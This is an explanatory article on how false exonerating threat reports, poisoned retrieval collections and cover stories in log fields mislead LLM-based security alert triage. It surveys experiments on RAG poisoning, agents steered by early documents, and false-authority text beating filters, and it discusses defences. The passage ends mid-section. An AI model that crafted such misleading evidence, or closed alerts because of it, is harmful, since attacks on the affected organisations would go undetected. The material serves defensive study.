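# False Threat Reports That Mislead AI Alert Triage, and How to Defend Against Them

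## How alerts are triaged and where published reports come in

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for signs of attack and handles the resulting alerts. Most alerts are harmless, so the team first triages each one, deciding whether to investigate or close it. Many teams now use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for part of this work. Some of these systems draw on threat reports, which are published analyses of attackers, their tools and the domains and servers they use.

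Anyone can publish a threat report, including an attacker. Before using a domain, the attacker publishes an expert-looking report in which they call the domain harmless and advise defenders to suppress alerts about it. When the domain later triggers an alert, the triage model retrieves the report, treats it as evidence and closes the alert.

### One alert, from detection to verdict

Suppose an employee's laptop connects to a domain registered four days ago. The SOC keeps records of such connections in a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store of logs from across the organisation. Detection rules check the records as they arrive. One rule matches connections to newly registered domains, which attackers often buy for a campaign, so it raises an alert.

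The alert holds little more than the laptop's name, the domain, the time and the rule that fired. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three-tier arrangement. A tier-1 analyst judges whether the alert is justified and how urgent it is, and escalates it if necessary. Tier-2 analysts investigate the escalated alerts in depth. Tier-3 analysts take the cases that tier 2 cannot resolve and otherwise hunt for threats that no rule has caught.

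To reach a verdict (malicious, benign or needs review), the analyst needs context. The organisation's own records show which program on the laptop opened the connection, whether other machines contacted the same domain, and what happened in the minutes afterwards. The rest comes from outside sources such as reputation services, where the analyst can look up the domain as an indicator. Indicators are domains, network addresses or file fingerprints that defenders use to recognise an attack. VirusTotal, the best-known reputation service, checks an item against dozens of security vendors' scanners and blocklists and shows how many flag it. A four-day-old domain will often have no flags, which is weak evidence because it fits a harmless new domain and an attacker's unused one equally well.

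Triage also draws on published threat reports. Most are incriminating, meaning they list indicators that belong to an attacker. Others are exonerating. For instance, a report might explain that a domain that keeps setting off alerts belongs to a software company's update service. An accurate exonerating report saves a lot of work, so an analyst with a long queue is glad to find one.

SOCs routinely use outside intelligence of this kind. SANS, a security training organisation, surveys SOC staff every year, and in the 2026 survey 80% of respondents said they bring threat intelligence into their operations and 68% said they apply it to incident response (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*). Only about 150 of the 444 respondents completed the survey's in-depth section on threat intelligence, so the 68% figure in particular may rest on a smaller group.

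A wrong verdict is either a false positive, which treats harmless activity as an attack and wastes an analyst's time, or a false negative, which treats an attack as harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so a false negative may never be caught.

Closing the laptop's alert affects only that alert. If the laptop contacts the domain again tomorrow, the rule fires again and an analyst can take another look. A suppression rule prevents this by stopping future alerts of a given kind from reaching analysts. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint lets a team write a suppression rule that matches a web address or network address and either resolves the matching alerts automatically or hides them. Hidden alerts disappear from the dashboard and from the feeds that other security tools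 read. In Defender for Cloud, another Microsoft product, a suppression rule can run with no end date, and deleting it later does not reopen the alerts it has already dismissed.

Suppressions also tend to stay in place. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examines a closely related practice, in which maintainers edit a detection rule so that it no longer fires in some circumstance. It estimates that 86.7% of these exclusions remain in force after three years, based on nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Over that period, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only coverage of an attack technique. These findings are about shared rule text, and suppression settings inside a particular company might be better maintained, though a team too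 busy to read its alerts seems unlikely to audit old exceptions.

The same study found that an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths by picking the right filename. An exclusion based on a domain the attacker owns is even easier to satisfy, because the attacker already satisfies it.

### Why alert volume pushes teams towards automation

Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts of one working SOC in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. Dhananjeyan and U quote figures from that study showing that the SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and that 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks, which is between two and fourteen a day. Organisations with fewer alerts also fall behind. In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) puts the load on enterprises at upwards of 3,000 alerts a day and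 writes that nearly half go uninvestigated in many organisations.

When real attacks are this rare, triage is hard for any classifier. If only 10 of 100,000 alerts are real attacks, a model that wrongly flags just 1% of the harmless ones produces about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also catches all 10 attacks, about 99% of the alerts it flags are false. A model that closes every alert misses all 10 attacks but is still 99.99% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a triage system. A more useful measure is the false-negative rate, the share of real attacks that the system closes. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical tolerance for alert filters in production at under 2%.

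A further 49% of the alerts in that SOC were what specialists call benign triggers. The rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. A false exonerating report makes the same claim about an alert. Because that claim is true of about half the alerts an analyst there sees, neither an analyst nor a model can dismiss it as far-fetched.

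### Where a language model fits in

A model can judge an alert from the alert's text alone. Rieger and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models this way on 178 alerts from a laboratory network, and a linear support vector machine, a simple and much older kind of classifier, got the best overall score. Several of those models are well behind today's, but better models would face the same difficulty with the laptop's alert because nothing in it distinguishes an attacker's new domain from a legitimate one. Designers therefore give the model context in three main ways.

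The most cautious use of a model is to summarise alerts for an analyst. Ordinary software collects the logs, the reputation result and any reports, the model condenses them into a few paragraphs, and a person decides. A false report can still do damage, because its conclusion may appear in the summary as a fact about the domain, with no mention of who published it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents relevant to a question and giving them to the model to answer from. It exists because a model's training ends on some date, and a domain registered four days ago is not in it. The system first cuts its collection of reports, blog posts and feed entries into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question the same way, picks out the passages whose lists lie closest and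 places them in front of the model together with the question. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, write this compactly. For a question q and a collection of documents d, the context C consists of the k documents with the highest similarity sim(q, d), and the answer is

y = LLM(q ⊕ C),

where ⊕ means joining the texts together.

This formula selects documents only by similarity, which measures whether a passage is about the domain, not whether it is true or who wrote it. That may matter little for a well-known attacker group, because there are plenty of accurate documents to fill the k places, but a brand-new domain may be named in only one document. Adding false documents to a collection so that a model will retrieve them is called corpus poisoning. If the collection includes public feeds and blogs, an attacker can poison it by publishing a false report.

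In the third design, the model works as an agent. It has tools, such as SIEM searches, reputation lookups and perhaps a web browser, and uses each result to choose what to look up next. It can follow the laptop's alert much as an analyst would, from the connection to the program that opened it and on to other machines. But it can also reach more text that an attacker may have written. Jia and colleagues note that a false document read early can steer later searches too.

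Agents make serious mistakes even when no one is trying to deceive them. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a live SIEM and had agents investigate 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them attack-related. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, with the same model and tools. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%, while the target for production filters is 2%.

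When an agent's searches found nothing, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts concerned, as though the lack of results were evidence that no attack had occurred. The agents also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though a closed alert gets no further review. A further design, built for the same study, adds one agent that challenges each proposed verdict and another that demands stronger evidence before closing. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts but sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other approaches.

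All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so these rates may not apply to an alert like the laptop's. The agents also searched only the organisation's own records and received no threat reports, true or false. Still, a newly registered domain leaves the kind of gap in the evidence that these agents misread, and a false report would fill that gap with a reason to close the alert.

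### What SOC staff use language models for

In the SANS survey that Crowley wrote up, 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them a defined part of the SOC's workflow. The other 43% use them outside any defined workflow, so a SOC's official architecture diagram may not show every place where a model reads a threat report.

The most detailed source on how people use the tools is *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 892 posts by security practitioners on three Reddit forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Triage and incident response was the most discussed use, accounting for 43% of the posts that discussed a use. Among posts describing uses already adopted, however, 28% concerned writing scripts and search queries, 26% reports and documentation, and 18% triage and incident response.

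In the posts on triage, people differ considerably in how much they trust the model. Some analysts use it to help them think. Others have it propose a verdict that a person must approve. One poster's team lets models assess noisy, low-impact alerts and passes only the outliers to people, so no one may ever see the mistakes a model makes on the rest. Only five posts describe full autonomy. In one, a self-described security chief has a system that isolates machines and disables accounts by itself.

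Reddit posters are a skewed sample, keener on new technology than their colleagues, and the researchers could not check anyone's job. The data also stop in September 2025, when reported use was rising quickly. The share of adoption posts that described active use rose from 27% in the middle third of the period to 58% in the final third. The figure of five is best read as a minimum from a year ago.

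Eleven posts described using models to write threat intelligence briefings, and one practitioner feeds published articles to ChatGPT and works from the summaries. A false report can enter a SOC through such briefings or summaries even if no model there has ever closed an alert.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only nine had evidence from real SOC data or operations. Only two of the nine concern language models. One is a trial that Microsoft ran on its own product, and the other followed 45 analysts through 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. Those analysts mostly wanted help understanding commands and editing text, and they made the high-stakes decisions themselves. Research on both triage and language models largely lacked tests against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Ndichu and colleagues do list poisoning of a model's context,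 through log entries and retrieved documents, among the acute risks as models move towards taking action.

### How a false report differs from other attacks on models

Prompt injection means hiding instructions to a model in text that it was meant only to read. For example, an attacker might plant a line in a log entry telling the model to ignore the alert. A false threat report can mislead the model without any such instruction. It makes claims about a domain in the format of an ordinary report, and any advice to suppress some alerts would also be normal in a genuine report that clears a domain. A filter that looks for hidden commands would therefore miss it, and a model trained to refuse such commands can still accept its claims.

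Training data poisoning changes the model. The attacker has to get text into the training set before training, and the effect can last until someone retrains the model. A false report does not change the model and has an effect only when the model reads it, so it can be about a domain that did not exist last week. Deleting the report from the collection ends its influence on future answers, but does not reopen alerts already closed because of it or remove a suppression rule based on it.

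The same report could mislead a human analyst, though a careful one might wonder why an unknown security firm had bothered to clear a domain that hardly anyone had heard of. A model may never check for this unless its designers build in the check. The check matters more when an attacker publishes the report before using the domain and before anyone else has described it, because no honest report yet exists to contradict the false one. Jia and colleagues have tried out this tactic, called front-running, in a small experiment.

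## How a false report changes a verdict

Only one published experiment seems to have tried exactly this attack. In *RAGRank*, the first version of *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) added a false report about an invented domain to a small collection of threat intelligence, then asked a language model about the domain. The model answered that the domain was benign.

### The experiment

The researchers, at the University of Texas at Austin, assembled about 300 excerpts to resemble a collection a SOC might build. They drew on articles and threat reports from security companies such as CrowdStrike and Darktrace, and on public material from sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters. Then they made up a domain whose name suggests Windows security updates. In their scenario, an attacker has set up the domain for a future malware campaign and wants defenders to ignore it.

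The attacker publishes a blog post under the name of a security officer at a security firm, neither of which exists. The officer describes an investigation, concludes that the domain serves updates for a browser extension, and advises readers to suppress alerts about it. When the researchers asked about the domain, the post came back as the top result with a similarity of 0.84, and the model called the domain benign. (The answer changed to "unknown" once the system also scored its sources for credibility.)

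The model cited three passages in its explanation: the investigation's conclusion, a clean VirusTotal result and the absence of any link to attackers. It treated them as findings that "collectively" pointed to a harmless domain, but all three came from the same post. The system had split the post into passages, which made one author's claims look like several pieces of evidence in agreement. The model did not cite the fourth passage, which advised suppressing alerts. Models' explanations do not reliably show what drove their answers, but this one suggests that the false claims were enough without the advice.

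The test used one post about one domain, and the paper reports a single answer from the unprotected system. It doesn't specify which model gave that answer, though the only language model it names is Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Google released in 2024. It also doesn't report a run without the post, so a reader can't tell what the model would have answered otherwise. The researchers placed the post in the collection themselves, and the model had no logs to search and no alert to close. The result shows that the attack can work against a plain retrieval system, but not how often it would work in a live SOC.

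### How the post reaches the model

Jia and colleagues also describe the attack formally. Let D be the collection of honest documents, D_m the attacker's documents and q the question. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two texts' lists of numbers, written φ(text):

sim(q, d) = cos(φ(q), φ(d)).

The value is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. The context C still holds the k most similar documents, but they now come from both sets and must reach a minimum similarity θ:

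C = top-k { d ∈ D ∪ D_m : sim(q, d) ≥ θ }.

The attack succeeds when

|C ∩ D_m| ≥ M,

that is, when at least M of the documents in the context are the attacker's. M stands for however many it takes to make the model base its answer on them.

M is harder to reach when false passages compete with genuine articles on the same subject. In another part of the study, the researchers asked five questions about well-known hacking groups and planted ten false passages for each. In four of the five cases, the system still retrieved at least one genuine article. A new domain has no such articles, and in the front-running test a single post supplied four passages. After the system scored its sources, the highest-ranked legitimate document had a similarity of 0.68 and apparently contained nothing about the domain. Retrieving more documents like it would have lengthened the context without contradicting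 the post.

Earlier attacks had to compete with honest documents. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced this kind of attack on retrieval systems. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time by adding five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. A large collection doesn't by itself protect against the attack, because the planted texts compete only with the few documents closest to the question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) described a later attack that needed only one planted text per question.

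The weak point of the formal model is M, because it assumes that an attack on any model succeeds at some fixed number of false documents. In practice, models differ enormously in how they respond to a false document once they receive it.

### Why the model accepts it

Some models follow a false text even when they can answer correctly without it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model on questions that each could answer correctly unaided. When they were given a wrong text and allowed to use their own knowledge, they answered correctly only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time, respectively. A model has no knowledge of its own about a domain registered four days ago, so it can't use that knowledge to check a report about the domain.

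Access to contradicting sources doesn't reliably help either. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested agents on four artificial webs containing 15,476 articles about invented people and events. Agents could search and read as much as they liked. In half the runs, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% in those runs, although several other articles contained the true answer. It made an average of 6.61 tool calls per question, barely more than the 6.45 it made without the false article. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

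Some models newer than GPT-5 do much better. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) planted false pages in the search results of 13 models that were answering requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Across all the attacks, the rate at which models recommended the attacker's product ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. A single page posing as an authoritative institution, the closest match to a false threat report, succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average and 27.3% at worst.

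Hidden instructions to the model worked in only 0.3% of cases. When Chen and colleagues hid false evidence in the same places, Gemini 3 Flash's failure rate rose from 2.3% to 18.2%. They attribute the difference to safety training, which deals mainly with hidden instructions.

A team cannot rely on choosing a robust model alone. Only 0.8% of the attacks in the main test succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini. But in a side experiment, the researchers planted three pages recommending a made-up add-on for a software agent, and the same model produced the command to install it in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models searched very little and suspect that they rely on knowledge from training. If so, that knowledge would protect them on familiar subjects but not on an invented add-on or a new domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the made-up add-ons, but it also rejected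 the genuine software or its add-ons in eight of ten cases with no attack. A triage model that did the same would send many harmless alerts to analysts.

### What the post offers as evidence

An analyst might reasonably give some weight to each kind of claim in the Texas post. But an attacker can make all the same kinds of claims about a domain they are about to use in an attack, and some of those claims will be true.

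The officer's main claim is that the domain delivers updates for a legitimate browser extension. The analyst wants to know whether this is true, but the officer gives no evidence for it. The officer also names neither the extension nor its maker, so the analyst has nobody to ask for confirmation.

The officer then says that the domain's traffic goes to addresses belonging to Akamai, a large company that delivers web content for other companies, and that the site has a valid security certificate from a well-known issuer. Both could be true of a malicious domain. Akamai serves many unrelated customers from shared addresses, so the address is weak evidence about any one of them. An ordinary certificate confirms only that its holder controls the domain, which the attacker does. The officer also refers to screenshots, but these are easy to fake, and a system that reads only text can't see them.

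The post includes a VirusTotal result in which none of 98 scanners flagged the domain. As with the laptop's domain, a clean result is weak evidence when nobody has used the domain yet. Even for domains in active use, the count is a rough guide. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), which used VirusTotal to check the sites that search engines cite, counted a domain as unsafe only if at least two vendors flagged it. The researchers chose that threshold to balance false positives against false negatives, so they accepted that it would miss some unsafe domains. The officer's statement that the domain has no links to known attackers is also weak evidence, because nobody has had a chance to observe any.

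A fact-checker could confirm the VirusTotal result and still be misled. The result shows whether any vendor had flagged the domain by the day the post went up, but the analyst needs to know whether today's connection is part of an attack. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of mix-up by planting documents that correctly answered a slightly different question from the one they had asked the model. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and test, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. Telling the model to check exactly what each piece of evidence supports helped somewhat. In a test with GPT-5 mini, the model gave the answer to the wrong question 14.3% of the time, down from 20.7%.

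The officer also says that security tools raise alerts about the domain because generic rules flag unusual "update" addresses and organisations often don't know which extensions their staff have installed. When the laptop's alert arrives, it looks like the false alarm the officer described. But an attacker who knows how common detection rules work could predict the alert as easily as an honest investigator could.

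Finally, the report advises suppressing alerts about the domain unless something new and anomalous appears. This exception offers less protection than it seems to, because suppressing the alerts also removes one of the main ways an analyst would notice a change.

### How an early document steers an agent

In the Texas experiment, the model retrieved once and answered. An agent searches repeatedly, in a process that *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes with a formula. In round t, the agent π produces a reasoning step r and a search query q from the original question Q and the history h of everything it has done and read so far:

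(r_t, q_t) = π(Q, h_{t−1}).

A false document that the agent reads in round one becomes part of h. It can then affect every later query and the agent's decision to stop searching and answer.

Suppose the agent handling the laptop's alert finds the officer's post in its first search. A natural next step is to check whether the laptop has a self-updating browser extension. Many office laptops do, so the agent finds one, takes this as confirmation and closes the alert. Without the post, it might have asked which program opened the connection and what that program did next. The logs it searched were genuine, and all the results it got were accurate.

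Zhang and colleagues recorded something similar in chemistry. They asked an agent for a compound's catalogue number and planted a document giving a molecular weight, 325.8. The agent recognised that this was not the catalogue number, but it searched for a compound with that weight anyway and returned the catalogue number of the wrong substance. An evaluator who saw only the final answer would find no trace of the planted figure.

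Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* that mistakes in early retrieval tend to pass to later stages as established facts, leaving those stages little opportunity to correct them.

*KidnapRAG* (2026) notes that an agent may read a poisoned document midway through a search and still reach its own answer, and describes an attack that uses a series of documents to redirect the search gradually. Timing may matter too, though the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues varied when one agent encountered a misleading document, and it adopted the wrong answer in 9 of 100 runs when the document came early and 15 of 100 when it came late.

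The choice of model also matters, but not consistently. Gemini 3 Flash was the most easily misled of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested, but it was the least affected of the three in the *Lazy Grounding* study on one set of search questions. The planted documents appeared in its search results every time, yet it opened one in only 2 of 100 runs, while another model did so in 74. A model's good results against one kind of misleading document are therefore weak evidence of how it will handle another.

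### Errors on honest reports

Models also misread threat reports that nobody has tampered with. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) excluded attackers from their study. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 real reports from a set of 350, which averaged 3,009 words, and asked for basic facts such as the group responsible and the software vulnerabilities it had exploited. The models missed 10–13% of the vulnerabilities, and about 30% of those they listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues attributed this to reports often mentioning other groups and attacks in passing.

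Asking the same question again sometimes produced a different answer, although the overall scores changed by at most two percentage points. GPT-4o's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, differing from it by 13 to 28 percentage points on average, depending on the type of fact.

Those three models are now old, but Meng and colleagues found related problems in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and several models built for security work. In one example, GPT-5 was given a Microsoft bulletin listing many vulnerabilities and a report that attackers had exploited one of them, and it concluded that they had exploited all of them. The general-purpose models had trouble most often with conflicting sources (35.9% of cases), followed by unfamiliar or emerging threats (33.7%). A false report can create both difficulties. The domain is unfamiliar when the report first appears, and if an honest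 researcher later exposes the report as false, the model has to choose between conflicting accounts.

Even without an attack, a model can mislabel harmless items as malicious, the opposite of the error an attacker wants. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) had models sort indicators from published threat reports into malicious and harmless. In one set of results, the model caught 239 of 251 malicious items but also labelled 51 of 52 harmless ones as malicious. A team that tested its system only on honest reports might decide that the model flags too many harmless items and adjust it to give more weight to exonerating statements, which would make a false report more effective.

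The "benign" answer in the Texas experiment was a different kind of failure, because the model found the document that discussed the domain, reported its claims accurately and reached the conclusion its author had stated. A model that extracted every fact correctly from all 350 reports in Mezzi and colleagues' set could still give the same answer, because that task doesn't require checking whether the author is telling the truth.

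## Finding every route by which an attacker's text reaches the model

In the Texas experiment, the researchers put the false post into the collection themselves. An attacker usually can't do that and depends on a route the system already provides, such as a web search, a subscribed feed or the logs. A team that lists these routes can close some and treat the rest with more care.

### How to list the routes

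The easiest way to find these routes is to work backwards from the model. The team takes a few dozen alerts that the system has already triaged and recovers everything the model read, including log records, tool results, retrieved passages and notes from earlier cases. It then traces each piece of text back to whoever wrote it. The team also lists any enabled source that didn't appear in the sample, because an agent may consult it later.

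For each route, the team first asks who can write the original text, not which company delivers it. If a commercial feed republishes blog posts, anyone with a blog may be able to get text into it.

Defenders also need to know whether text is still labeled with its source when it reaches the model. The model in the Texas experiment might have treated the passages more cautiously if each had been labeled with its post's title and author.

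The last question about each route is whether its text can lower suspicion. An entry in a list of malicious domains can only raise suspicion, so it is of little use for hiding an attack. A team worried about false reports that clear malicious activity can start with text that can make an alert look harmless and leave such lists until later.

| Route | Who can write there | Does the text keep its origin? | Can it lower suspicion? |
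|---|---|---|---|
| Open-web search | Anyone who can publish a page | The web address often survives, but it doesn't prove who the author is | Yes |
| Shared feeds and community comments | Members, or anyone who registers | The feed's name often survives, the contributor's may not | Comments and "harmless" votes can; a list of bad indicators can do so only by leaving something out |
| Log fields, emails and files | Anyone whose traffic or mail reaches the organisation | Yes, if the system labels each field | Yes |
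| Case notes and an agent's memory | Analysts and agents, who may be repeating an outside claim | Often only the last writer's name | Yes |
| Training data | Whoever supplies the examples or the trained model | No | Yes, for a whole class of alerts |

Some services combine several routes. On VirusTotal, for example, registered users can comment on a domain and vote it harmless or malicious. A triage tool that fetches only the number of vendors' scanners flagging the domain exposes the model to the vendors' mistakes. If it fetches the comments too, the model may also read something the attacker wrote.

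### Which outside sources deployed agents consult

Vendors describe their agents' sources in general terms. According to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent looks up domains, network addresses and file fingerprints in Google Threat Intelligence and VirusTotal. It also searches the customer's logs, checks when an indicator first appeared there, and reads the case's tags and priority. Google doesn't say whether the agent searches the open web, whether it reads VirusTotal's user comments, or whose reports it receives through Google Threat Intelligence.

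The agent doesn't always reach those lookups. It first assesses the alert's own details and ends the investigation if it rates the alert as low risk. Text in the alert that lowers suspicion could therefore prevent the checks that might have exposed it.

A verdict can also take effect without human review. Google's *Agentic Automation* describes an example workflow that closes an alert automatically when the agent is highly confident that the alert is a false positive, and sends less confident verdicts to an analyst. In such a workflow, a false report could do damage just by making the model more confident that an alert is a false positive.

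Microsoft Defender has a similar agent that resolves alerts by itself when it classifies them as false. The agent automatically activates three plugins (connections to tools and data), for Defender, Microsoft Threat Intelligence and the agent's own functions. For phishing alerts, Microsoft also lists tools that analyse email text and open suspicious files and links in a safe environment. The agent can't avoid attacker-written text when it handles these alerts, because the suspicious email is the evidence.

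Microsoft doesn't say which published reports its threat intelligence draws on, or whether the triage agent can search the web. The agent is part of Security Copilot, for which Microsoft lists a "Public web" plugin. Security Copilot uses any available plugin without extra setup. The triage agent's own list of three plugins suggests that it doesn't search the web by default, but a customer would need to confirm this.

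Customers can add more routes. Microsoft lists outside services that work with Security Copilot, including AbuseIPDB, where users report abusive network addresses, and the community edition of GreyNoise, which tracks internet scanning. Dropzone AI, which sells an automated SOC analyst, supports more than 100 integrations, including VirusTotal, GreyNoise and PhishTank. Its software selects which sources to use in each investigation, and the company advises customers to enable as many as they can. Each added source needs its own entry in the list of routes. More sources give a model more chances to find contradicting evidence, but a source that only repeats another doesn't provide an independent check.

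Where documentation leaves a gap, a buyer can ask the vendor whether any tool fetches public pages, whether reputation lookups return users' comments, and whose reports the threat intelligence includes. The buyer can partly check the answers against the agent's records. Google says its agent links to the sources of the threat intelligence it found. Splunk, another maker of SOC software, has its agent list the tools, evidence and connectors it consulted. These records show what the agent used on past alerts, but they can't rule out a source it hasn't used yet.

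### Notes, memory and training data

An attacker's claim can also reach a model indirectly, through an analyst's case notes. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, describes triage workflows in which an agent reads comments on past cases and looks for patterns. Suppose an analyst relied on the officer's post to close the first alert about the laptop's domain, and wrote in the case notes that the domain serves browser updates. A model that later reads the notes will find the claim presented as the analyst's finding, with no link to the post unless the analyst cited it. Deleting the post from the collection would leave the note in place.

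Microsoft's agent can turn an analyst's correction into a lesson that it applies to similar alerts. So far, this works only for email and collaboration alerts. An analyst has to choose to teach the agent, and an administrator can later see who taught each lesson and reject it. These controls are useful, but the record does not identify the report that may have persuaded the analyst.

An attacker's text can also reach the model through its training data, though this route is slower. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tested this by fine-tuning two small open models, which means training them further on examples of one task. They used 1,100 made-up alerts, including 100 malicious ones from a single user that were all mislabelled as benign. Both models then called all of that user's malicious test alerts benign, compared with 20% for a Llama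 model and 71% for a Qwen model tuned on correct labels. Both poisoned models were 82.7% accurate overall, up from about 18% before tuning, so a team that looked only at that improvement might have adopted one. But about 85% of the ordinary alerts were harmless, so a model that called everything benign would have scored about as well and also missed all of the user's attacks. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many attacks by other users the poisoned models caught, so it is unclear whether the models missed only that one user's attacks.

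A SOC can accidentally poison its own training data. If it fine-tunes a model on past verdicts, every alert about a real attack that was closed because of a false report becomes a training example of a harmless alert.

### Why filters for instructions miss arguments

An attacker's text can instruct the model to do something whatever the evidence shows, or it can give the model an argument for reaching the attacker's conclusion itself. Common defences against prompt injection target instructions. They search for text that addresses the model or gives it a command, or they warn the model to treat everything it reads as data.

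A filter that removed every instruction without error would still leave every claim about the domain in the officer's post. It would remove at most the advice to suppress alerts. Warning the model to treat the post as data wouldn't help either, because the model's job is to use data to decide whether a domain is harmless.

The team could tighten the filter to remove any claim that a domain is harmless, but that would also remove the honest ones. An honest report about one domain and a false report about another could be identical except for the domain's name, so a filter that reads only the text can't distinguish them. It needs information from outside the text about the author or the domain.

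Two experiments with text in log records show how differently models respond to orders and to other kinds of persuasion.

### Orders and false authority in log fields

Many log fields contain whatever an outsider sent. A web server may record the URL a visitor requested, the browser name sent with the request, and any username the visitor tried to log in with. An attacker can therefore put text in front of a triage model just by sending a request, without needing a password or anyone to go looking for the text.

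In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated log records of common attacks, such as attempts to slip database commands into a web form, and added text to one attacker-controlled field in each. They then asked the model to classify the record, summarise it or recommend a response.

They tried four kinds of added text: direct orders to the model, false claims of authority, formatting that imitated the system's own output, and orders made to look like encoded data. They also compared four levels of defence. The weakest was a plain prompt. The next labelled each field and told the model the contents were untrusted. The other two kept those labels and either added a keyword filter or restricted the model's answers to fixed forms. With three tasks, this made 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious records.

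Direct orders never got a malicious record classified as benign, under any defence. A simulator based on earlier research had predicted that they would succeed 92% of the time against the plain prompt. The orders that imitated encoded data failed in all three tasks. False authority and imitated formatting were much more effective:

| Defence | False authority, classification | False authority, summaries | Imitated formatting, classification | Imitated formatting, summaries |
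|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 68% | 49% | 17% | 96% |
| Labelled fields and a warning | 15% | 44% | 17% | 75% |
| Labels, warning and keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Labels, warning and fixed answers | 33% | 24% | 16% | 38% |

The model could evidently recognise the attacks, since it never classified a record containing a direct order as benign. The false claims of authority changed how it weighed the same kind of evidence. Labelling the fields helped a great deal, but the keyword filter showed no sign of protecting classification further. The rise from 15% to 22% is within the study's margin of error, roughly 7 to 9 percentage points on each figure.

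The rise to 33% with fixed answers is probably real. Pandey and Bhujang point out that restricting the model's answers can't stop it from reading the false claim first. They suggest that with fewer answers available, the model's deference to the claimed authority led it to choose benign more often.

Summarisation was the most vulnerable task overall. In the worst condition, 96% of summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, yet none explicitly labelled the record benign. A monitor that searched summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures. Even in the cautious design where a model only summarises and a person decides, the person may never learn that there was an attack.

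When recommending a response, the model advised against action because of false authority in 34% of cases with the plain prompt and in 11–21% with the defences. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 11.8% with fixed answers.

The study used one old, small model and synthetic records, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. Its examples of false authority also combine a false claim about the record with a request for a particular verdict, so they aren't pure arguments.

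### Innocent explanations in log fields

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested newer models and separated the two kinds of text more cleanly. The tests used a simulated company modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. For each alert, the triage model received up to 25 related events and some background, such as a person's role and usual hours. Its prompt included a rule to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction.

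Canale first added fixed, instruction-like text to fields an attacker could write to, and compared each case with and without it. In the harsher version of the test, the text appeared in every such field of the attack's own events. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, closed one case because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and called the affected cases malicious. About 10% of verdicts changed for unrelated reasons, so flash-lite's single failure means little.

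Canale then let the attacker adapt. A second model, also flash-lite, wrote text for fields the attacker controlled, such as a command line or the justification for an emergency login. It received only the triage model's verdict and tried again if the case stayed open. The texts that worked were cover stories that presented the activity as routine work, such as authorised maintenance, and contained no instructions.

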